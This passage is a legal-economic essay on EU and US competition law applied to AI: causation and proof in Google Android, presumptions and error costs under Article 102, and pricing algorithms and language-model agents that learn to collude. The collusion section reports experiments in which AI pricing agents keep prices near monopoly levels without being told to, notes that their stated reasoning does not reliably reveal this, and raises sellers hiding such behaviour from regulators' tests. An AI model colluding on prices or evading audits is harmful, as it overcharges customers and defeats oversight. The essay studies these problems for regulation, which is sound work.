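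Kokott had explained that the comparison would have been very hard because a counterfactual has to be realistic and credible, and nobody could plausibly say what Google would have done instead or how users would have responded. These markets depend on innovation, access to data and network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and Google's strategies had already influenced how people behaved.

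One slightly uncomfortable consequence is that the more thoroughly a firm has changed a market, the less an authority may be required to say about what the market would look like otherwise. But requiring more seems worse, because a firm could escape liability by making the comparison impossible. For a chatbot, there will often be less excuse for leaving out the comparison, because its developer can give some customers a different version and compare the results.

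The conduct also doesn't have to be the only cause of the effect. Google argued that Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android, might have failed for reasons other than the restrictions. The General Court considered it enough that the agreements had closed off the phone makers that might have sold it. For another part of its causal finding, the court used evidence of intent from Google's statements and documents, which showed that Google had knowingly tried to limit market access for incompatible versions of Android.

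### Is the proof too weak?

In court, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group supporting Google, argued that the General Court had confused correlation with causation. It also argued that the General Court had made legality depend on whether people actually download rival apps, when it should depend on whether they are free to. Gigaset, a phone maker also supporting Google, added that people's choices may simply reflect what they like.

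Some lawyers also doubt the final ruling. In *Google Android*, Van Gerven, Leslie and colleagues ask how the Court can require authorities to consider all relevant circumstances but let the Commission leave out Android's free licensing model as a whole. They contrast this with *Qualcomm*, which the Commission lost because it had overlooked that an important customer had no viable alternative to Qualcomm's chips and would not have split its orders anyway.

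They also question the Court's refusal to require an "as-efficient competitor" test in every case. That test asks whether a rival as efficient as the dominant firm could survive the conduct. An authority that doesn't apply it needs another way to distinguish rivals that lost unfairly from rivals that were just worse. The Court answered that in markets like these, high barriers and network effects may prevent an equally efficient rival from ever emerging, so the test would make little sense.

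Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, conclude that the ruling effectively lowers the threshold for proving abuse in digital markets. Crofts (2026), in *EU's win against Google eases burden on antitrust investigators*, also sees the ruling as helping regulators, but points out that they still have to prove the causal link.

Wolters Kluwer's *Google Android*, a commentary on the judgment, answers these criticisms by arguing that the Court kept the focus on effects and refused only to prescribe a method for proving them. It reasons that courts never know for certain whether conduct did harm, so they decide whether the evidence as a whole makes the theory of harm probable enough. Insisting on one economic test would, in its view, be another kind of formalism.

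That seems right about method, and the criticism about correlation is partly misplaced, because the Commission inferred the bias from years of observations as well as download figures. The General Court thought it irrelevant to the case whether the conduct restricted competition or was only capable of doing so, since the Commission had relied on effects observable over a long period. The ruling therefore gives much weaker support to a regulator that has little more than a plausible mechanism.

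It is harder to say how well judges will catch mistakes under such a flexible standard. The General Court did reject the finding on revenue-sharing, because the Commission had wrongly assessed how much of the market the payments covered and had misapplied the as-efficient competitor test. But those errors concerned things that could be calculated, and a mistaken judgement about why people didn't download a browser would be harder to spot.

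### Fault and penalties

Fault matters more to whether a firm deserves punishment than to whether its conduct is unlawful. Under Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on enforcing the competition rules, the Commission may fine firms that break Article 101 or 102 "either intentionally or negligently". It can order a firm to stop without establishing intent or negligence. In 2018 the Commission fined Google and gave the company 90 days to end the unlawful practices.

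The condition for fines is not very demanding. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had coordinated their prices after a law firm advised them that their arrangement was legal. The Court of Justice held that this bad advice did not protect them from a fine if they could not have been unaware that their conduct was anticompetitive, even if they did not realise that it broke the law. That test is easy to apply to price coordination, but it is much less clear what a company "could not have been unaware of" when its chatbot has picked up a behaviour in training that nobody looked for.

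US law separates the two questions more sharply, because the Sherman Act, its main antitrust statute, provides for both criminal and civil cases. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers had been phoning one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. They said they did this to comply with a separate law on price discrimination. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had the effect of fixing prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended that effect.

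The Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. Either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect can establish a civil violation, but in a criminal case the prosecution must prove intent, and the jury must decide whether it has done so. The Court worried that, because the line between illegal conduct and ordinary business is often unclear, the threat of criminal punishment for an honest misjudgement could deter companies from useful and lawful conduct.

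However, the intent it required was fairly modest. If the conduct had anticompetitive effects, it was enough that the defendants had known these would probably follow. A manager who regretted the effect on prices but had expected it could still be guilty.

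## Who must prove what, and the cost of errors

Google lost its argument about product quality partly because it had the burden of proving it. Rules about proof decide many such cases, and they matter even more when nobody planned the harm and there is no memo explaining it.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different things. The legal burden determines who loses if the judges remain unconvinced. The evidentiary burden determines who has to produce evidence next, and it can pass between the parties during a case. Much of the recent argument about Article 102 concerns which of these burdens a presumption shifts.

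### From accusation to justification

Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003 places the legal burden of proving an infringement on whoever alleges it. A firm that wants an exemption under Article 101(3) must prove that it meets the conditions. Article 102 has no written exemption, but the courts let a dominant firm argue that its conduct was objectively justified, and the firm must prove that too.

Suppose a dominant flour mill gives bakeries an 8% discount if they buy at least 80% of their flour from it. Under the 2026 guidelines on Article 102, the case would go roughly like this:

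1. The Commission proves that the mill is dominant and that the discount amounts to exclusive dealing, which means requiring or rewarding customers to buy all or most of a product from one firm.
2. The law then presumes that the discount distorts competition. The mill can try to rebut this, for example with evidence that the offer lasted two months and reached only a few bakeries.
3. If that evidence is weak or purely theoretical, the presumption stands. If it is strong enough, the Commission has to assess all the relevant circumstances, including the mill's market power, how much of the market the discount covers and how long it lasts.
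4. If the Commission establishes a distortion, the mill can still try to justify the discount, and it now has the legal burden.

At the last step, the mill might argue that guaranteed orders let it send out full lorries and charge less. It would have to show that the savings are real and result from the discount, that they offset the harm to customers, that no less restrictive deal would achieve them, and that effective competition survives. The European Commission's reason for this burden is that the firm is well placed to know about such benefits and disclose them. The Commission also considers it irrelevant whether the firm intended the benefits. Harm that the firm did not intend can likewise count against it.

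The mill brings evidence in its own defence at both the second and the fourth step. If judges can't tell at the second step whether the discount was capable of excluding rivals, the mill should win, because the Commission always had the legal burden on that point, but if they can't tell at the fourth whether the discount reduced costs, the mill loses.

Although an abuse doesn't require intent, evidence of intent can make one easier for the European Commission to prove. Suppose the mill's contracts never mention 80%, and the discount starts at 50 tonnes a month, which is nearly all the flour a typical bakery uses. The Commission will in principle treat this as exclusive dealing only if there is evidence that the mill intended to require or encourage exclusivity. Otherwise, it has to make its case without the presumption.

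### Why the Commission wants presumptions

The authority used to have less to prove in exclusive dealing cases. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), a case about vitamins, the Court of Justice treated exclusivity agreements and loyalty rebates as abusive because of their general effect on competition. The company could offer a justification, but it couldn't argue that its own rebates were harmless.

The Court changed this in 2017, in a case about Intel's rebates to computer makers. If a firm submits evidence that its conduct was not capable of restricting competition, the Commission has to examine whether it was. De Ridder (2025), in *Varieties of an Effects-Based Approach to Abuse of Dominance*, reads this and later judgments as requiring the firm only to cast doubt on the alleged effects, with supporting evidence, and not to prove that they were impossible.

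The *Intel* case also shows how much work a full inquiry can take. The Commission tested whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's rebates. The test took up 151 pages of its decision and, by one estimate, two years of work. The General Court then found errors in the test and annulled the decision. In *Qualcomm*, the company submitted its own test of this kind, and the Commission needed only five pages to reject it. De Ridder admits that comparing page counts is a bit shallow, and the Commission lost *Qualcomm* as well, for other reasons. Still, checking a firm's analysis is clearly less work than building one from scratch.

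### The sliding scale

Under paragraph 58 of the European Commission's 2026 guidelines, the more likely a type of conduct generally is to distort competition, the less evidence the Commission needs about the particular case.

| Type of conduct | Example | What the Commission must establish | How the firm can respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preferencing | A search engine favours its own shopping service | This conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals | Dispute either finding, or justify the conduct |
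| Exclusive dealing | The flour mill's discount | The firm is dominant and the arrangement is exclusive | Dispute those facts, rebut the presumption, or justify the conduct |
| Conduct harmful "by its very nature" | A railway company removes track that a rival needs | The conduct belongs to this category | Dispute the classification, or attempt a justification that is very unlikely to succeed |

Self-preferencing means that a dominant firm treats its own products better than its rivals'. It can take many forms, some of them harmless, so the European Commission has to prove its case in full. One relevant factor is whether the treatment is likely to influence users regardless of the favoured product's quality. The Commission considers this especially relevant when the conduct relies on a behavioural bias, as in *Google Android*.

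The railway example comes from a real case, in which a Lithuanian company that was losing a customer to a competitor dismantled a stretch of track the competitor needed to provide the service. A firm has no economic interest in such conduct except to restrict competition, so the Commission can skip the analysis of effects.

De Ridder explains why a firm can rebut the presumption about exclusive dealing much more easily than the one about conduct like the railway's. The first rests on experience of what usually happens, so it makes sense to let a firm show that its case is unusual. The second rests mainly on a judgement that the conduct has no value worth protecting, and an unusual market doesn't change that.

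This category need not depend on a wicked motive. De Ridder quotes Gregory Werden, who has written about the "no economic sense" test, on someone who burns down a rival's factory. The fire excludes the rival even if the culprit is a pyromaniac who never thought about profit.

The courts have not decided whether a firm can avoid this category by proving that its conduct could not have excluded anyone. The European Commission thinks this defence could succeed only in very exceptional cases. It has promised to change its practice if the courts require the same proof as they do for restrictions by object under Article 101.

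### The 2024 draft and its critics

The Commission's first draft of the guidelines, published in August 2024, was more rigid. It presumed exclusionary effects for five practices: exclusive supply or purchasing agreements, exclusivity rebates, predatory pricing, some margin squeezes and certain forms of tying. In a margin squeeze, a dominant firm leaves too small a gap between the price it charges rivals for an essential input and the price it charges its own customers. Tying means selling one product only together with another. The draft was even stricter about "naked restrictions", its term for conduct like the railway's.

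Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025), in *The European Commission's draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses*, supported rebuttable presumptions in general because they could speed up very long cases and encourage firms to disclose evidence that only they have. But they objected that the presumption about tying had little basis in economics, since tying is often how innovations reach consumers. They also objected that the draft set no standard of proof for a rebuttal, since too high a standard would make the presumptions almost impossible to rebut.

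Their most serious objection was that the draft in effect reversed the burden of proof, which they doubted the courts would accept. De Ridder calls this a misreading because, for practices such as exclusive dealing, the draft shifted only the evidentiary burden. That seems legally right, though it may not reassure a company that can't tell how much evidence is enough. De Ridder agrees that for naked restrictions the draft fully reversed the burden, and that firms would find it practically impossible to meet. De Ridder still cautiously defends the approach, because society loses little when an authority wrongly prohibits conduct that has no useful purpose.

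Other critics thought the presumptions were too weak to help the Commission much. Firms could also respond by flooding it with submissions, all of which it would have to examine.

The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 3 September 2026, and they have applied since 10 October. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes a move away from the draft's broad system of presumptions. The final guidelines add a sliding scale and keep an explicit presumption for exclusive dealing, now with examples of evidence that could rebut it. Practices such as tying still have their own legal tests. The Commission added a short paragraph on theories of harm, which Akman and colleagues had asked for, and wrote that firms with a market share below 40% are unlikely to be dominant.

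The law firm Freshfields argues that, despite the changes, the goal is still to lower the bar for intervention, and that the Commission emphasised the judgments that make its work easier. White & Case considers the bar relatively low for conduct that doesn't involve prices, and the efficiency defence hard to satisfy. The standard for a rebuttal remains vague. A firm must show "with sufficient evidence" that its conduct doesn't distort competition, which sounds more demanding than casting doubt on the Commission's case.

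### How much evidence should a rebuttal take?

Salop (2017), in *An Enquiry Meet for the Case*, treats a presumption as a starting estimate of how likely harm is, which is then revised using evidence about the particular case. A stronger presumption requires stronger evidence to overcome it.

Salop's main example is a type of conduct that is harmful in two cases out of three. At that rate, 200 of 300 discounts like the mill's would harm competition and 100 would not. The mill submits a study showing that an equally efficient rival could have matched its prices. Studies are imperfect, so suppose one would reach this result for 80 of the 100 harmless discounts and 80 of the 200 harmful ones. Half of the 160 discounts with a favourable study would then be harmful. A favourable study is twice as likely for a harmless discount as for a harmful one, which is just enough to cancel the presumption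 of harm.

A better study might clear only 40 of the harmful discounts. Then 40 of the 120 discounts it cleared, or one in three, would be harmful, and the mill should win. But if nine out of ten discounts of this type were harmful to begin with, a favourable result would have to be nine times as likely for a harmless discount as for a harmful one to make the odds even.

This assumes that the study addresses the effects of a discount that did depend on exclusivity. According to Salop, evidence that the discount never depended on exclusivity removes the basis of the presumption, which then carries no weight. If the firm instead accepts the basic facts and argues that other circumstances prevented harm, the presumption is weaker but still carries some weight.

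If courts often misread a certain kind of evidence, a firm should also need more of it to rebut the presumption. In the extreme case, the law might do better to allow no rebuttal. The Wolters Kluwer commentary on *Google Android* applies similar reasoning to EU law. It treats the Commission's presumptions as estimates that harm is likely, and argues that their legality depends on whether the Commission is willing to engage with evidence against them.

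### The cost of being wrong

Investigating every case thoroughly, without presumptions, would be expensive and would still produce errors. These errors can be false positives, which condemn harmless or useful conduct, or false negatives, which allow harmful conduct to continue. De Ridder adds that a correct decision can come so late that it does no more good than a false negative.

The classic argument for taking these costs into account comes from the American judge Frank Easterbrook (1985), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, first published in 1984. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*, he wanted the law to minimise the total cost of harmful practices that the law misses, useful practices that it condemns or deters, and the legal system itself. Hylton (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, applies the same idea to the choice between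 two legal standards, comparing how often each leads to a wrong result and what those errors cost.

A simple version of the calculation looks at one category of conduct and uses six quantities:

- *p* is the share of cases in the category that are harmful.
- *F* is the cost of condemning a harmless case.
- *M* is the cost of missing a harmful case.
- *k* is the cost of an inquiry.
- *a* is the share of harmless cases that an inquiry wrongly condemns.
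- *b* is the share of harmful cases that an inquiry wrongly clears.

The average cost per case then depends on what the authority does with the category:

- Condemning every case costs (1 − *p*)*F*, because the only errors are the harmless cases.
- Permitting every case costs *pM*, because the only errors are the harmful ones.
- Investigating every case costs *k* + (1 − *p*)*aF* + *pbM*, which is the price of the inquiry plus the errors it still makes.

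As an invented example, suppose each kind of error costs 100 and an inquiry costs 10. The inquiry wrongly condemns 10% of harmless cases and wrongly clears 30% of harmful ones. The expected cost of investigating a case is then 20 + 20*p*, where *p* is the probability that the case is harmful.

| Share of harmful cases | Condemn all | Permit all | Investigate each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 22 |
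| 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 38 |

Permitting and investigating cost the same when 100*p* = 20 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Investigating and condemning cost the same when 20 + 20*p* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.67. The authority should therefore permit the conduct if less than a quarter of cases are harmful, condemn it if more than about two-thirds are, and investigate in between.

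This roughly matches the sliding scale. *p* is close to 1 for conduct such as removing a rival's railway track, and somewhere in the middle for self-preferencing. A rebuttable presumption is a compromise between a flat prohibition and a full inquiry, because the authority condemns by default and investigates further only when a firm offers evidence worth examining. *Optimal Sequential Investigation Rules in Competition Law* (Kerber, Kretschmer and von Wangenheim, 2008) also looks for intermediate solutions, by asking how deep an investigation should go.

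If the cost of an inquiry, *k*, rises from 10 to 20, investigating is best only when *p* is between about 0.38 and 0.58. At 30, one of the two blanket rules is always at least as good. A test like the two-year one in *Intel* would have to prevent very costly errors to be worthwhile.

### Numbers that nobody has

Easterbrook believed that false positives do more harm than false negatives. If a firm abuses its power, high profits should attract competitors who eventually fix the problem, whereas a bad legal precedent can last for decades. If we reflect this belief by doubling *F* to 200 in the example, the authority should permit the conduct when fewer than a third of cases are harmful, and condemn it outright only when more than about 81% are.

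Easterbrook's assumption that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals is much more controversial than the method of minimising the combined costs of errors and decisions. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, calls decision theory a neutral tool but argues that American conservatives have tilted it against enforcement by exaggerating false convictions and playing down false acquittals. Thomas Lambert also endorses the method but doubts the assumption. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, defend the assumption but concede that it is very difficult to test.

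The values of *p* and *M* are rarely known either, and reasonable guesses can lead to opposite rules. Suppose everyone agrees that 45% of cases are harmful and keeps the other original numbers. Someone who puts the loss from a missed harm at 25 should permit the conduct, someone who puts it at 100 should investigate, and someone who puts it at 400 should condemn every case. People who disagree about how bad the harm is therefore can't use the formula to settle their argument.

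Past cases are an unreliable guide to *p* because authorities pursue the ones that look worst. The rule can also change *p*. If the law condemns a whole category of conduct, careful firms may abandon its useful forms, and the firms that continue may be those with the most to gain from excluding rivals.

The authority doesn't always need precise figures, though. With the original numbers, investigating would be the best choice for any *p* between 0.25 and 0.67. Early inquiries also help to show how often a new practice does harm, a benefit the formula leaves out. This supports Monti's suggestion of starting with effects cases. But the authority learns from those cases only if its inquiries are reasonably accurate, which is hard to guarantee for a practice as new as manipulation by chatbots. If *a* and *b* were both 0.5, an inquiry would be no more accurate than a coin toss, and even a hundred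 inquiries would reveal nothing about *p*.

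## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Rules about proof matter only if the law covers the conduct, and competition law may not cover harm that emerges from what pricing software learns. Many sellers now let software set their prices. If rival sellers' programs each learn to keep prices high, customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel, although nobody agreed on anything.

### How prices stay high without a deal

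Economists distinguish collusion from high prices alone. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it by the strategies that produce the prices. Each colluding firm rewards its rivals for charging a high price by continuing to charge one itself, and punishes them if they undercut it.

In Harrington's example, two firms each choose a low or a high price. Each earns 2 per round if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1.

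In a single round, the low price is always the better choice, so both firms charge it and earn 2. Over many rounds, the threat of retaliation can keep prices high. Suppose each firm answers a price cut with two rounds of low prices. A firm that undercuts gains 2 at once but then earns 2 instead of 4 in each of the next two rounds, losing 4 in total. If it cares enough about future profits, it will keep its price high, even if the two firms never communicate.

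Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software could find such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry is the long-run profit the program expects from charging a certain price in a certain situation, such as "we both charged the high price last time". The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. After each round it updates one entry:

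new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation)

Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit. Suppose *α* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.95, and the program's estimate for undercutting is 70. It undercuts and earns 6, but the rival is about to retaliate, and the program's highest estimate for any price in that new situation is only 50. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.95 × 50), or 68.35. The estimate fell even though the price cut made money immediately. After enough rounds like this, the program stops undercutting.

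In the simulations, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one of them cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and prices then gradually recovered. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. The programs still colluded substantially when there were three or four sellers.

The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Harrington describes an early version of the experiment, with only two possible prices, in which collusion emerged after an average of 165,000 rounds. That is about 115 days if prices change every minute, but much longer if they change daily.

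The result is also disputed. Calvano and colleagues themselves warn that high prices alone don't prove collusion. In earlier simulations by other researchers, programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish anyone, held back output even more than programs that could. They had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a detailed re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who found too little evidence that this type of program systematically learns to collude.

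German petrol stations provided evidence from a real market. According to Hartline and colleagues, a study by Assad and colleagues that first appeared in 2020 found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, point out that margins rose only where all the local competitors had switched. That looks more like coordination than like one station getting a better pricing tool, though it doesn't show what the programs had learned.

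### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need a long training period in each new market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had separate copies of GPT-4 set prices for two simulated competitors. In each of 300 rounds, each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They didn't mention coordination or retaliation, or that its competitor was a computer.

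The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One version added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other added that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competition law. The finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

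To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues looked for mentions of price wars in the models' notes. They found 239 such sentences, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then rewound the simulations, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. The model set substantially higher prices, so the notes affected its pricing.

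It is less clear that the models would punish a competitor that undercut them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. Only one of nine language models prompted but not trained for the task punished the cut. Others had reached high prices by following crude rules, and most models that wrote about price wars never waged one.

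Tran and Yu also trained a small model against different opponents. The model learned to keep its price high but not to punish price cuts when a rival copied the model's last price, and it learned to match price cuts when a rival kept undercutting it. When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs could earn the same cartel-like profits, but only the model trained against the undercutting rival punished a price cut, and it did so in just four of nine training runs. The same harm to customers can come from different learned behaviour, and a regulator who looks only at prices can't tell which behaviour caused it.

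Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that, across nine models, the models' stated reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion.

The high prices also depend on conditions that may be rare in practice. Most early experiments paired identical or very similar programs. Keppo and colleagues used the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, varied the sellers, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

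| Sellers in the market | Price rise |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient models, told to maximise profit over a long period | 22% |
| One patient model and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

An impatient seller has less reason to give up today's sales, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when to retaliate. Customers didn't benefit when the models differed in size, because the larger one set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices rose with three sellers, so one extra competitor may not fix the problem, but they fell with four or five.

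*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model and its instructions. Models that set one price each round using a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when models instead used summaries of their own profits to choose a range of prices periodically. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

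### Harm without an agreement

Article 101 applies only to agreements, decisions by associations of firms, and concerted practices, which are a looser form of coordination. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act refers to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, which courts have come to read as requiring an agreement. Harrington quotes phrases judges use to explain this requirement, including "meeting of minds" in the US and "concurrence of wills" in the EU.

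Firms that collude usually communicate, then adopt collusive strategies, and then charge high prices. Harrington argues that only the communication is unlawful under section 1. If firms reach the same strategies just by watching each other's prices, American courts call this tacit collusion and allow it.

The courts have a practical reason. If two petrol stations raise their prices by the same amount on the same morning, they may be colluding, or wholesale petrol may have become more expensive. Judges can't observe what the managers were thinking. It is also hard to say what a court should order the stations to do, because, as the American judge Stephen Breyer pointed out in a 1988 case, a firm can hardly set its prices without considering how its competitors will react.

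Harrington applies this to two managers who independently buy learning software. Neither understands how it works or knows what the other has bought. Profits dip and then rise, and each manager keeps the software. The managers haven't communicated and never expected the programs to collude, so they have no common understanding. Harrington also doubts that a court would find a meeting of minds between the programs themselves, because it would have to accept that software can understand and share a plan.

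Some lawyers reply that programmers are responsible for their software and can make it comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that compliance, as the courts now define it, means not communicating with competitors, so a program that coordinates only through its prices already complies.

Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, sees a similar gap in Article 101 for programs that coordinate without human input. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing American law can be applied to such programs, because the assumptions that justify tolerating tacit collusion between people don't hold for algorithms. Sethi has a point, since a court can test a program in ways it can't test a manager. But that mainly removes a reason for tolerating the conduct, and a prosecutor would still have to persuade judges to find an agreement where no one communicated.

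In the EU, the "object or effect" test applies only if there is an agreement or other coordination of the kind that Article 101 covers. The Irish beef processors had agreed to a plan, so the Court could examine its object and dismiss their good intentions as irrelevant. If their software had learned to hold back output by the same amount, a court might never have reached the question of object. Showing that the managers had been careless would not help either, because negligence matters for a fine only once there is an infringement.

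A case is easier to build when competitors share information through the same software. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Under that theory, a court can examine a human decision, the decision to share the data. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning is clear, but an agreement between competitors is still missing when programs learn separately from public prices.

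### Ways to close the gap

The bluntest solution is to ban the software, as San Francisco has done with algorithms for setting rents. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, class this as a per se rule and object that it also excludes programs that make the market more competitive. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports that supporters claim benefits such as rents that fall faster in a downturn. A blanket ban makes sense only if useful programs are rare or their benefits are small.

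Restricting the exchange of data is a narrower remedy. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data access as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. However, such a restriction would do little about programs that learn from prices anyone can look up.

**Banning certain properties.** Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, whatever their owners intended. Regulators can in principle inspect a program's code or test how it responds to data, which they can't do with a manager's strategy. In the two-firm example, the law could ban programs that base a firm's price on its rival's past prices. Harrington stresses that this rule is an illustration and would not be sensible in real markets, where firms have legitimate reasons to respond to competitors.

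Harrington suggests judging such a ban by a likelihood ratio:

probability of prohibiting a collusive algorithm ÷ probability of prohibiting a competitive one

If a test catches 80% of collusive algorithms and wrongly catches 10% of competitive ones, the ratio is 8. But as with the flour mill's discount, the share of harmful cases also matters. If only 50 of 1,000 algorithms are collusive, the test would catch 40 of them and 95 competitive ones. Harrington acknowledges that the ban would also fail if the properties that help firms collude were the same ones that make the algorithms efficient.

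Testing has limits too. In their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues point out that it is hard to learn much about a neural network's behaviour from its code, and that no one can try every possible input. A seller could also hide the collusive behaviour during tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Forcing price cuts, as Tran and Yu do, is a more direct way to look for punishment, but it requires access to a copy of the seller's system.

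**Auditing the results.** Hartline and colleagues would leave the program closed and examine the prices it charged. Their measure is calibrated regret, which is roughly how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one, given its competitors' prices at the time:

regret = the largest possible average of *u*(replacement price) − *u*(actual price)

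Here *u* is the profit in a given round, which is the number of units sold times the difference between the price and the unit cost. Every round with the same actual price must use the same replacement price.

For example, a shop with costs of €5 a unit sells 100 units a day at €10 and would sell 130 at €9. It earns €500 a day but could earn €520 by charging less, so its regret is €20 a day. A competitive seller would cut its price to earn the extra money, but a colluding one doesn't because the cut would provoke retaliation. If regret stays high, the shop fails the audit and breaks the rule, even without proof of communication or intent.

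The audit would also catch a program that keeps its price too high only because it has settled on that price, although Harrington wouldn't call that collusion. Hartline and colleagues describe their definition as "consequentialist" because it applies to the outcome of a particular run, not to the program itself. In EU terms, this is an unusual mixture, because the evidence concerns results, as in an effects case, but failing the audit is enough for a violation, without further inquiry into harm to the market.

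An auditor can't observe how much the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original method therefore required the seller's program to try every price with some probability. The 2025 version drops that requirement by assuming the worst case for prices the seller never tried.

A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If the shop's unit cost were €7, it would earn €300 at €10 and only €260 at €9, so the higher price would look competitive. A seller passes if any cost the auditor considers possible would justify its prices. Hartline and colleagues show that programs can pass this way while keeping prices too high. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, which brings back some of the case-by-case work the audit was supposed to avoid.

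**Treating the firms as jointly dominant.** EU law has another route through Article 102. Several independent firms can hold a dominant position together, and the European Commission's 2026 guidelines confirm that this doesn't require an agreement. Where the firms have no formal links, the Commission considers whether:

1. they can easily arrive at a common approach, such as following the market leader's price;
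2. they can tell when one of them departs from it;
3. the prospect of retaliation, or of a return to normal competition, is enough to discourage departures;
4. competitors and customers are too weak to disrupt the arrangement.

The Commission has rarely used this approach, but it expects algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance because they can help firms coordinate in complicated markets and make competitors' behaviour easier to observe. The Commission does not need to prove that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation, as long as a credible deterrent exists.

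This avoids the agreement requirement, but dominance is lawful in itself, so the Commission must still prove an abuse. That doesn't require intent. The main harm here, though, is that customers pay too much. Excessive prices can be an abuse under Article 102, but the guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors and don't explain how to prove that kind of abuse.

The other difficulty is that the test still assumes some mutual awareness. The Commission writes of competitors' "common perception" of how the coordination should work, and of firms that know a price cut would provoke a response. Programs that punish price cuts might fit that description if a court is willing to attribute their behaviour to the firms, but programs that have learned to keep prices high without punishing cuts fit it poorly, even if customers pay the same prices.

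Changing what sellers earn may work better than adding a warning to their instructions. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two sets of instructions, though prices were lower overall. A warning in the instructions reduced high prices without eliminating them. When Garra deducted expected damages from the sellers' profits, prices came close to the competitive level. But a real company would expect to pay damages only if a court could find it liable, and the lack of an agreement between sellers may prevent that.

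A law can therefore cover harm regardless of intent and still miss harm that emerges from learning, if the conduct must first meet a condition designed for human minds. "Agreement" is such a condition in competition law, and "purposefully" could become one in the AI Act. Harrington's ban and the audit both avoid such conditions by defining the violation by what a program does, but someone must then specify the forbidden behaviour precisely enough to test for it. This is hard even for prices, which regulators can compare numerically.

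## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation: "with the objective, or the effect"

Whether "purposefully" excludes unplanned manipulation from the AI Act's ban depends on how courts read Article 5(1)(a). The fullest official reading is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published this text in February 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that July. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an academic summary of the July version, gives the same core conditions for the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

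### Four conditions and the links between them

The Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban covers both providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of material distortion, meaning an appreciable impairment of people's ability to decide on an informed basis, which leads to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
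4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

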